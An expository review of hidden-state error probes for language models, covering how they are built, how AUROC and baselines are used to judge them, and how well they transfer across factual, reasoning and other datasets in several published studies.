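# How well hidden-state error detectors transfer across tasks and domains

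## What a hidden-state error detector is and how its transfer is measured

A hidden-state error detector is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while producing an answer to predict whether that answer is correct. The model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a vector for each token, typically a few thousand numbers long, called a hidden state or an activation. The detector, or probe, takes one of these vectors and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct. It usually needs no search engine or second model, so it takes very little compute to run.

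Probes do well on questions similar to those they were trained on and usually do worse on others. Researchers disagree about how much worse, and why. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes across ten datasets and concluded that models contain several correctness signals, each specific to a skill. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue from experiments on truth and lying that poor transfer does not establish that conclusion, because a probe trained on one dataset can miss a signal that all the datasets share. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a probe needs access to the model's internals. Many of these models have seven or eight billion parameters, and the largest have about 70 billion.

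### Building a detector

The method goes back to *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 short sentences on six topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general scientific facts), about half of them false. They fed each sentence to a model, recorded a hidden state, and trained a small neural network to tell the true sentences from the false ones. They always trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B (both open models from Meta), compared with 50% for guessing.

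Many later researchers replaced the neural network with logistic regression, which performs about as well according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). Many also replaced the ready-made sentences with the model's own answers, and most of the transfer literature uses the resulting method.

The experimenter asks the model a large set of questions with known answers, often several thousand, and has each reply marked as correct or incorrect. In an example from Orgad and colleagues, the question is "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and the model replies with a sentence that names Hartford. Orgad and colleagues mostly used a text-matching rule, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer before any wrong alternative. Azizian and colleagues used another language model as a judge. For programming tasks, the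 experimenter can run the code against unit tests. The marking method affects the result. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried three automatic methods on three question-answering datasets, and the probes trained on a language-model judge's marks performed best. Each model needs its own training set because different models make different mistakes.

The next step is to choose a hidden state, which means choosing a layer and a token. Experimenters usually try several layers and keep the one that does best on validation data, often a middle or later one. The choice of token can matter a lot. With Mistral-7b-instruct answering trivia questions, Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC (a score explained below, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.71 from the last generated token and 0.85 from the last token of the answer itself, "Hartford" in the example. Other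 researchers read the hidden state before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.881 from the last token of the prompt, against 0.657 for a predictor that uses only the prompt's length. A probe on that token can estimate whether the model is likely to succeed, but it cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question, because both answers follow from the same hidden state.

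The last step is to fit the classifier. For each answer $i$ the probe computes a total, $z_i=\theta^\top h_i+b$. In notation adapted from Azizian and colleagues, logistic regression finds the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\bigl(1+\exp(-y_i z_i)\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_j^2$$

$N$ is the number of marked answers, numbered by $i$. The hidden state $h_i$ for answer $i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers (3,584 in Qwen 2.5 7B, the main model in that study). The mark $y_i$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The probe direction $\theta$ is a vector of $d$ weights, and $\theta^\top h_i$ multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the products. The bias $b$ is a single number that shifts every total by the same amount. The last sum adds up the squares of all $d$ weights $\theta_j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty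 on large weights.

The first term penalizes answers whose totals fall on the wrong side of zero. A correct answer adds about 0.05 to the sum if its total $z_i$ is 3, but about 3.05 if its total is −3. The probe converts a total $z$ into a score between 0 and 1 by computing $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a total of zero becomes 0.5.

The penalty is meant to keep a probe with thousands of weights from fitting accidents in its training data. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains probes on a second model that reads the first model's output. At the software's default penalty, performance was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on training examples than on test examples, and tuning the penalty removed most of that gap. Such tuning doesn't stop a probe from relying on a pattern that holds throughout the source dataset but nowhere else. Checks that use source data can't reveal this problem, so the probe has to be tested on another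 dataset.

### AUROC, and what it leaves out

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of correct answers that score above it against the share of wrong answers that do. It is more useful to read AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*).

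Suppose a probe scores two correct answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong answers at 0.6 and 0.2. That makes four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

If we swap the marks so that the correct answers have the 0.6 and the 0.2, only one of the four pairs is in order and the AUROC is 0.25. On a reasonably large test set, a value this far below 0.5 means that the probe separates right from wrong on the new dataset, but backwards. Ying and colleagues saw this with a probe they trained on a dataset where the prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B to play a dishonest person, so that true statements went against what the user expected. The probe's AUROC on ordinary true and false statements was about 0.28.

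Some researchers therefore report an absolute AUROC, $\max(a, 1-a)$, where $a$ is the ordinary value. Orgad and colleagues do so in their transfer tests, to allow for signals that reverse between datasets. This is reasonable for testing whether the hidden states contain a usable signal along the probe direction, but misleading as a measure of a working detector. An AUROC of 0.28 becomes 0.72, which looks like decent transfer even though the detector tended to rate wrong answers as more trustworthy than correct ones. Flipping the scores would fix this, but knowing that they need flipping requires labelled answers from the target dataset. The absolute AUROC also can never fall below 0.5, so averaging it across datasets can make a useless probe look better than chance. A probe that gets 0.46 on one dataset and 0.54 on another averages 0.50 by the ordinary measure and 0.54 by the absolute one.

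AUROC also ignores the actual values of the scores. If the four scores in the first example were 0.99, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.92, their order and the AUROC would be the same, but a system that flags everything under 0.5 would flag nothing. The ranking of answers and the threshold that divides accepted answers from the rest can therefore transfer separately. The bias $b$ in the formula has no effect on the ranking but a large effect on the threshold.

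Azaria and Mitchell's results show the difference between AUROC and accuracy at a fixed cut-off. They tested their classifier on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, about half of them true. Using layer 28, the AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 was only 64% because the classifier labelled too many sentences true. When they used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off, near 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. This required several dozen hand-labelled sentences from the new setting. Alongside AUROC, Srey and colleagues report a related measure, expected calibration error, which is how far the scores are from the actual rate of correct answers. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers that score around 0.8 are right.

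An AUROC means little without a baseline. The usual one is an output-probability baseline, which uses the probabilities (or the raw logits behind them) that the model gave to its own tokens and needs no training. In the trivia example above, where the probe reached 0.85, Orgad and colleagues got 0.75 by taking the lowest logit among the answer tokens.

### What counts as a new task

Five datasets come up again and again in this literature:

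- TriviaQA is a collection of trivia questions, with several accepted wordings of each answer.
- Natural Questions consists of real queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia.
- SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia passages that contain the answers.
- GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems, according to *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025).
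- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite a common misconception as the answer.

A dataset's name does not fully determine the task. Azizian and colleagues describe TriviaQA and SQuAD as reading comprehension with a supporting passage, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages from all their datasets because the models made too few mistakes when given them. Finding an answer in a passage is rather different from recalling it from training, so results under the same dataset name may not be comparable.

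"Out of distribution" is an even looser term. Researchers use it for almost any test on data that differ from the training data, whether slightly or greatly. A new dataset for the same task is a mild shift. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) trains a probe on TriviaQA and treats Natural Questions as out of distribution, though both consist largely of short factual questions. Azaria and Mitchell changed the topic, such as from cities to animals, but most of their sentences followed a simple pattern. A move from TriviaQA to GSM8K changes the skill from recall to multi-step arithmetic. This is a harder test, and Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found in *No Answer Needed* that probes that read only the question generalised poorly to mathematical reasoning.

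The answer format can also change. Srey and colleagues sort seven datasets into short answers, yes-or-no verification and multiple choice, and report transfer within groups separately from transfer between them. This is more informative than a single average, but the groups also differ in the skills they test, so a drop between them can't be attributed to format alone. The prompt can change too, even when the questions stay the same. In the same study, asking the model to reason before answering often made it harder for a probe to separate correct from incorrect answers, even though the answers were no less accurate.

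These categories are only a rough guide to how well a probe will do. *Grounding Probes* took probes trained on RAGTruth, a benchmark of model outputs based on supplied documents, and tested them on HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark. On question answering, the AUROC was between 0.837 and 0.943, depending on the model that supplied the hidden states. On summarisation, it was between 0.643 and 0.704, which was 0.10 to 0.17 lower than the RAGTruth result, even though RAGTruth also includes summarisation.

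### Correct answers and true statements

In Azaria and Mitchell's main experiment, the model read a sentence it had not produced, and the classifier judged whether the sentence was true (statement truth). An error detector instead judges whether the model's own output is right (answer correctness). Authors often cite results on one as evidence about the other, but there are at least two reasons to be careful with that.

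One reason is that the errors differ in kind. Most of the false sentences came from swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", which a model would rarely write. A model's own mistakes are answers it gave a fairly high probability, so they tend to be plausible, and there is less reason to expect the hidden state to show clearly that they are false.

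The other is difficulty. Hard questions get more wrong answers, so a correctness probe can score well by detecting hard questions, without detecting anything about the answer. Datasets that pair a true and a false sentence about the same element or city mostly prevent this. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of difficulty in models that run the same layers repeatedly. Question length and the number of proof steps required predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.758 for the hidden states. Features like these may well relate differently to error on another dataset, and the probe would then lose accuracy there even if some deeper signal carried over.

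Azaria and Mitchell's results suggest that the gap is real but don't establish its cause. Accuracy at the layer that did best on unseen topics was 71% on those topics but 60% on sentences that the model had generated, or 66% with a better cut-off. The generated sentences were also vaguer. For example, human judges marked as false a claim that Lima averages one hour of sunshine a day, which Azaria and Mitchell note is true in winter.

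Some experiments fall in between. *LUMOS* (2026) gives the model a question followed by a correct or an incorrect answer and reads the hidden state at the end, so the model might not have chosen that answer itself. Ying and colleagues studied statement truth and lying, and a model can lie about something it would otherwise get right. Their reversed probe shows that a signal can flip, but not that an error detector can.

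### Why transfer matters

For a single narrow job, poor transfer is tolerable. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 marked answers were enough for a useful probe on short questions of the same kind, and a team could produce that many in a few days. A general-purpose assistant is harder to cover because its users ask about things that nobody listed in advance, often in long exchanges where marking the answers is expensive, and sometimes nobody available knows the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that using a trained detector means assuming that future questions will preserve the patterns in its training examples, and that reliable uncertainty estimates matter most when this assumption fails. The probe's score doesn't show when that happens, because the formula returns a number between 0 and 1 for any hidden state. A score of 0.93 looks the same on a trivia question as on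 a question about a drug interaction that resembles nothing in the training set.

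## First transfer tests and the ten-dataset experiment

Three early studies tested whether a detector trained on one task works on another, and they reached different conclusions. Their results are hard to compare because the studies differed in what they predicted, how they scored it and which baseline they used. Orgad and colleagues then applied one procedure to ten datasets and used the results to argue that the signals are skill-specific.

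### Predicting what a model knows

In the earliest of the three, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict, from a question alone, how likely they were to answer it correctly. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers and counted the correct ones. A question with 20 correct answers went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". An extra output layer produced the prediction, and training adjusted the whole model along with that layer, whereas training an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged. A good result therefore shows that the model can learn to predict whether it will answer correctly, but not that its hidden states contained this information before training.

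On new TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, it got 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion task. The arithmetic score is higher than the TriviaQA score, presumably because some sums are so much harder than others that ranking them is easy. A detector trained on data that includes the target task is a better comparison. When Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic to the training data, the AUROC on arithmetic rose to 0.987.

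That second version trained on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA. It did much better on LAMBADA (0.853) and Python (0.881), as expected, because it had trained on both. Neither version had trained on GSM8K, but the AUROC on this early held-out-task test still rose from 0.624 to 0.752, which suggests that training on a mixture of tasks helps. However, the added arithmetic task is close to what GSM8K requires, so the gain may come more from that task than from the variety of tasks.

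The predicted probabilities transferred worse than the rankings did. On LAMBADA, the version trained only on TriviaQA gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better) was 0.431, while predicting 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. On GSM8K, the TriviaQA version was mostly underconfident and the four-task version was overconfident.

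It is also unclear how much of the prediction was specific to the model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with different pretraining data. Model A gave an average probability of 0.463 to questions that only A answered correctly, and 0.408 to questions that only B answered correctly. Model B showed a similar gap in the other direction. The prediction was therefore partly specific to each model, but the small gap suggests that much of it reflected how hard the question was for models in general. An estimate of general difficulty could transfer from trivia to code without any signal that a particular answer was wrong. The prediction also depended on more than the question's wording. The 52-billion-parameter model gave 18% to an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, but 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer, even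 though training for the prediction had used only bare questions.

### Unanswerable questions

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, based on a narrower test. They gave models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. Models often make up an answer when the passage doesn't contain one, and the researchers wanted to know whether the hidden states still distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. They used three open models with 11 to 30 billion parameters and three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. For each model and dataset, they trained a logistic regression on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token.

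They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the probe flags). With an ordinary prompt, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 83 to 90 out of 100 on SQuAD, 86 to 87 on Natural Questions and 76 to 78 on MuSiQue. Scores fell when a probe was tested on a different dataset, but they stayed well above those of classifiers trained on the model's initial word embeddings, which contain no information about context. Slobodkin and colleagues concluded that the probes largely detect an abstract signal of answerability rather than shallow features of one dataset.

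However, the embedding classifiers are a very weak baseline, with scores between 15 and 48. We can calculate from the numbers of answerable and unanswerable test questions that flagging every question as unanswerable would score 67 on SQuAD, 82 on Natural Questions and 57 on MuSiQue. A transferred probe could beat the embeddings by a wide margin and still do worse than this rule. Even the in-domain probes beat it by only about 4 to 6 points on Natural Questions.

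The three datasets also pose the same task, so the test provides little evidence about transfer between skills. Answerability isn't the same as answer correctness, because a model can get an answerable question wrong. Slobodkin and colleagues did find evidence that the signal affects behaviour. When they removed it from the first token's hidden state in Flan-UL2, one of the models they tested, F1 at recognising unanswerable SQuAD questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. They fitted and tested this removal on SQuAD alone, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the same signal on other datasets.

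### Unsupported statements in longer text

The least encouraging early result came from *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had Llama 2 13B summarise news articles, continue conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked every part of a response that the supplied material didn't support, whether or not it was true. The probe combined hidden states from every layer and every token in the response. To test transfer, the researchers kept the amount of training data fixed, trained the probe on one or two tasks and tested it on another.

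The table gives F1, here on a scale of 0 to 1, for detecting responses with at least one unsupported part. The last two columns are baselines. One uses the average log-probability of the response's tokens, and the other flags responses at random at a rate chosen on validation data.

| Tested on | Trained on one other task | Trained on both other tasks | Trained on the same task | Log-probability | Random flagging |
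|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.65–0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.81–0.84 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.06–0.71 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

CH-Wang and colleagues describe these results as a lack of transfer. That fits the restaurant descriptions, where the transferred probes did no better than random flagging. It fits the news summaries much less well, because probes trained without any summaries scored within 0.05 of one trained on them.

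The lowest F1, 0.06, came from a probe trained on summaries, which flagged almost none of the faulty restaurant descriptions. About 28% of the summaries contained an unsupported part, compared with 54% of the descriptions, so the probe may have learned to flag too rarely. It might still have ranked the descriptions fairly well, but F1 can't show that because it depends on a cut-off.

Transfer could also fail within a single task. CH-Wang and colleagues made a second set of errors by editing the supplied material or the reference text, and trained probes on those. When tested on the model's own errors, these probes had an F1 of 0.71 on restaurant descriptions and 0.83 on conversation, compared with 0.90 and 0.94 for probes trained on the model's own errors. For restaurant descriptions, changing where the errors came from hurt performance about as much as changing the task.

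CH-Wang and colleagues offered two explanations for the poor transfer. Each probe may have relied on confounds, features that accompany errors in one dataset but not in others. If so, training on many more tasks might isolate a consistent signal. Or there may be no consistent signal. Probes trained on a mixture of two tasks did about as well as probes trained on the better of the two alone, which doesn't show which explanation is right.

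### The ten-dataset experiment

Orgad and colleagues considered earlier results mixed because detectors performed worse on new datasets but still better than chance. They wanted a broader test with realistic output, and used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama 3 8B. The four models answered in free text of any length, always choosing the most probable next token.

The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the answer, so the researchers first had to locate the answer. For tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, they used a simple rule. Otherwise they searched for the reference answer, and if that failed they prompted Mistral-7b-instruct up to five times to extract the answer. They discarded any question where this didn't work, so that the probe couldn't use a failed extraction as a clue that the answer was wrong. Most datasets had 10,000 training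 and 10,000 test examples, but Math had about 2,000 and 650, and Winobias had about 1,500 of each.

The next table shows the in-domain results for Mistral-7b-instruct. The "subtracted baseline" is the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, which Orgad and colleagues used for comparison in their transfer test. The last column shows the best of the twelve logit and probability scores they tried on each dataset.

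| Dataset | What the model has to do | Probe AUROC | Subtracted baseline | Best output-probability baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recall a fact | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | Recall and combine several facts | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Movies | Name the actor who played a role | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA with passages | Combine facts from supplied text | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
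| Natural Questions with passages | Find an answer in supplied text | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Winobias | Decide which profession a pronoun refers to | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Winogrande | Decide which person or thing a pronoun refers to | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| NLI (natural language inference) | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Math | Solve an arithmetic word problem | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
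| IMDB | Label a film review positive or negative | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

These probes beat the output-probability scores on every dataset, often by a lot. Orgad and colleagues then tested probes trained on each dataset on the other nine, giving 90 source-target pairs per model. For each target, they used the layer and token that had worked best for a probe trained on that target, and trained the probes from the other nine datasets at that same position.

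They reported each result in two forms. One was the absolute AUROC. The other subtracted the baseline from it:

$$g_{s\to t}=\max(a_{s\to t},\,1-a_{s\to t})-b_t$$

Here $a_{s\to t}$ is the ordinary AUROC of a probe trained on the source dataset $s$ and tested on the target $t$, and $b_t$ is the AUROC of the lowest-logit baseline on the target, which is the same for every source. On TriviaQA, the baseline's AUROC is 0.75. A probe from another dataset with an AUROC of 0.80 there would have a gain $g$ of 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. A probe with 0.70 would have a gain of −0.05, although 0.70 is far better than guessing.

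Most pairs had an absolute AUROC above 0.5, which looks like the moderate transfer that earlier researchers had reported. After the subtraction, few pairs showed a positive gain, and those were mostly between tasks that call for similar skills. One group was TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, where the model has to recall facts without a passage. The other was Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which Orgad and colleagues class as common-sense reasoning. The other three models showed the same broad pattern.

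Because probes rarely beat the logits on a new kind of task, Orgad and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent transfer probably came from information already available in the logits, and that earlier evidence for a universal signal may have been overstated. The remaining gains appeared between tasks requiring similar skills, so they also concluded that models probably have many "skill-specific" mechanisms for encoding whether an answer is right. They advised using probes mainly on the task they were trained for.

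### Does the conclusion follow?

The negative result for broad transfer from single-source probes is more convincing because the design favoured transfer in two ways. The choice of layer and token relied on labelled answers from the target dataset, which nobody would have when using a detector on a new task. Absolute AUROC also inflates the scores of weak probes. On a test set of 650 Math questions with about half the answers correct, a probe whose scores were unrelated to correctness would still average about 0.52.

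The target's labels help only to a limited extent. A probe trained on Math may work best at the layer where signals peculiar to arithmetic are strongest, and that layer isn't necessarily the best one for a probe transferred from TriviaQA. Orgad and colleagues suggest exploring other combinations of layer and token to improve transfer.

A bigger problem with the subtraction is that a probe that only equals the baseline may be using different information. Suppose answers A and B are correct, and C and D are wrong. A probe scores the four answers 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and a baseline scores them 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. Each ranks the correct answer higher in three of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so both have an AUROC of 0.75 and the gain is zero. But the probe wrongly ranks C above B, while the baseline wrongly ranks D above A. Averaging the two scores gives 0.7, 0.6, 0.45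 and 0.4, which ranks both correct answers above both wrong ones and raises the AUROC to 1.

Real scores are unlikely to complement each other this neatly, but the example shows that a probe can transfer a signal the logits lack even when its gain over the baseline is zero. Ruling this out would require checking whether adding the probe's score to the baseline improves it, or whether the probe can still separate right from wrong among answers with similar logits. The subtraction does show whether to replace a readily available baseline with a probe from another task, but not whether to use both. In most cases there would be little reason to replace the baseline.

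The possible gain also varies greatly between datasets. On TriviaQA, the in-domain probe beats the baseline by 0.10, so a probe trained on another dataset has no gain if it scores 0.10 below the in-domain probe. The margin is even smaller on Math with Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the baseline scores 0.89 and the in-domain probe 0.95. On Winobias with Mistral-7b-instruct, the difference is 0.39. Whether a probe shows a positive or negative gain therefore depends partly on how weak the baseline is on that dataset.

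This matters most for the common-sense group, where the subtracted baseline was close to guessing, at 0.48 on Winogrande. If Orgad and colleagues subtracted that figure unchanged, every probe had a gain of at least 0.02 on Winogrande, because the absolute AUROC cannot fall below 0.5. Other scores computed from the same outputs reached 0.61 on Winogrande and 0.64 on NLI, and subtracting them instead would have reduced every gain on those datasets by at least 0.10. The factual-recall group is better evidence, because there the lowest logit was as good as any other output-probability score.

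On NLI, with the base version of Mistral-7b, the lowest logit had an AUROC of 0.49, but the average logit over the answer tokens reached 0.93, higher than the best trained probe (0.88). The average *probability* over the same tokens had an AUROC of 0.02, an almost perfect ranking in reverse. Ordinary confidence wouldn't produce such a contrast. More likely, right and wrong answers differed in some simple way, such as which of the three permitted labels the model wrote. A probe could also use such a difference, which would have little to do with common sense.

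A probe trained on Winobias could also rely on a shortcut. The dataset's sentences test gender stereotypes about professions, and models tend to make more mistakes when the correct answer goes against the stereotype. The probe could do well by detecting those sentences, which wouldn't help it on Math or TriviaQA. Its poor transfer would then come from a confound in the source dataset, as in the first of CH-Wang and colleagues' explanations, and wouldn't show that the model lacks a more general signal.

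Skill is also hard to separate from format in these groups. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies all require recall, but they also all use short questions without a passage, and the answers are often names. Orgad and colleagues built Movies partly to test whether transfer depends on the type of error or on the diversity of the dataset. Every question in it asks who played a certain character in a certain film, so it tests recall with very little variety. Movies still groups with the other recall datasets, which is some evidence for a grouping by type of error, but it doesn't separate recall from the short-answer format that all three share. Azizian and colleagues later built a matrix of seven datasets, which allows a check on these groupings.

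Transfer between TriviaQA and Math was asymmetric, which fits the skill-specific account poorly. Probes trained on TriviaQA transferred to Math better than Math probes transferred to TriviaQA. If recall and arithmetic had entirely separate signals, transfer should be poor in both directions. Orgad and colleagues list this asymmetry among the patterns they could not explain.

The cause may simply be the amount of data. The Math probe had roughly 4,000 weights but only about 2,000 training examples, compared with 10,000 examples for TriviaQA, so it was probably noisier. Another possibility is that wrong answers in both tasks share a general signal, but those in Math also carry a stronger signal specific to arithmetic. A probe trained on Math would then rely mainly on the arithmetic signal, which doesn't help with trivia, while a probe trained on TriviaQA could learn only the general signal,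 which works on both tasks.

The experiment also doesn't justify the word "mechanism". A probe's AUROC measures how well a direction in the hidden states ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It doesn't show how the model computes that information, or whether two directions come from the same process. Orgad and colleagues showed that in models of seven or eight billion parameters, a detector trained on a single dataset usually offers little beyond the output probabilities on a different kind of task. Each probe in their matrix was trained on only one dataset, so the results don't show whether a detector trained on many would do better.

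## Which kinds of task transfer to one another

Orgad and colleagues found that probes transfer mainly between tasks that need similar skills, but those tasks often had similar formats too. Later experiments cover code, long chains of reasoning and professional fields such as law. Some change the topic, prompt or difficulty while keeping the rest of the task much the same, which shows more clearly what transfer depends on.

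### Factual questions

Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six, using three models of up to eight billion parameters. Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all contain general-knowledge questions, transferred to one another. Biology questions (BioASQ) and maths problems (GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP) were isolated from the rest. The results were similar at both layers and both token positions tested.

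This supports the factual-recall group in the ten-dataset experiment, although Azizian and colleagues also class TriviaQA as reading comprehension. If the models were given TriviaQA's supporting passages, the TriviaQA probe transferred from finding answers in a text to recalling them, which would be evidence against grouping tasks by skill. The biology result also fits that grouping poorly, because biology questions depend heavily on recall too.

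Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested transfer from TriviaQA to narrower factual datasets in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had answered. Their probe direction was the average hidden state for questions the model got right minus the average for those it got wrong. On new TriviaQA questions, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, depending on the model. Without further training, it scored 0.73 to 0.88 on naming the country a city is in, 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth years of notable people, and 0.59 to 0.77 on which country won an Olympic event.

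In five of the six models, the probe did better on cities than on the trivia it was trained on. Some cities are much better known than others, so those questions may be easier to rank by difficulty. But the wording of the question doesn't seem to explain the transfer. A classifier trained on text embeddings of the questions, which contain nothing about the model being tested, beat the probe on TriviaQA in five of the six models but did worse on cities in all six.

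The choice of training dataset affects transfer even among factual questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports results for probes trained only on TruthfulQA. Across eight models, their average AUROC on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to verify) was between 0.39 and 0.66, compared with 0.61 to 0.96 for probes trained on the dataset they were tested on. On HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probe scored below chance, between 0.18 and 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99.

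One possible reason is that TruthfulQA selects for common misconceptions, so familiar-sounding answers are often wrong in it, even though they are often right in other datasets. A probe that learned to classify familiar answers as wrong would then make errors on those datasets. TriviaQA covers many topics and doesn't select for misconceptions, so a probe trained on it is less likely to learn such a rule. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that probes trained on TriviaQA transferred more widely than those trained on their narrower datasets, which they attribute to TriviaQA's diversity.

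### Mathematics and other reasoning

The same TriviaQA probes were close to useless on GSM8K, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60. The AUROC was lowest for the 70-billion-parameter model. Training on more trivia questions didn't help. Probes trained on GSM8K itself performed reasonably well, so the hidden states contained usable information about success on these problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may have distinct directions.

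However, the TriviaQA probes scored 0.78 to 0.86 on a dataset of simple sums, such as 5 plus 2, which is better than they did on most of the factual datasets. Arithmetic itself therefore doesn't seem to cause their failure on multi-step word problems.

It may also depend on how the models answered. They solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, which suggests they mostly gave an answer without working it out in writing. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B solved 9% of GSM8K problems when told to give only the answer and 85% when told to reason step by step. A probe that reads the hidden state before the model writes any reasoning has to predict whether the calculation will succeed.

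Probes transfer better when they read the hidden state after the model has done some reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to write long chains of reasoning, which often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. They divided each chain into stretches that end in an answer, had another language model mark each answer right or wrong, and trained a small classifier to predict those marks from the last-layer hidden state at the end of each stretch. They used three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, the harder MATH, and AIME, a difficult competition) and one dataset of multiple-choice logic problems, KnowLogic.

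With an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH, compared with 0.84 for the probe trained on MATH. The MATH probe scored 0.83 on GSM8K, compared with 0.82 for the GSM8K probe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer between logic and mathematics is unreliable, but their results are better than that suggests. The probe trained on KnowLogic, a logic dataset, scored 0.77 on GSM8K and 0.74 on MATH, which is 0.05 and 0.10 below the in-domain probes. The MATH probe scored 0.63 on KnowLogic, close to the in-domain score of 0.67. Only the GSM8K probe did badly on KnowLogic, scoring 0.56.

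In the 70-billion-parameter model of the same series, the KnowLogic probe reached 0.84 on GSM8K and 0.87 on MATH. The probe clearly transferred, but we can't work out how much performance it lost, because the paper's appendix repeats the smaller model's in-domain scores for every other model, apparently by mistake. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from a different developer, is an exception. Its MATH probe scored only 0.55 on GSM8K, so a probe can fail to transfer even between two datasets that test the same broad skill.

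Long reasoning may help probes transfer because it leaves similar traces in the hidden state whatever the subject. For instance, the hidden state might reflect whether the model has reached the same answer twice or has just found a contradiction. A probe could use such cues in both logic and mathematics, but they don't exist yet when it reads only the question. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

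Mehrafarin and Konstas made a much larger comparison, of 25 tasks in six types: arithmetic, logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic. They copied a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. Their probe predicted whether this second run would give the right answer, which is slightly different from predicting whether the original answer was correct.

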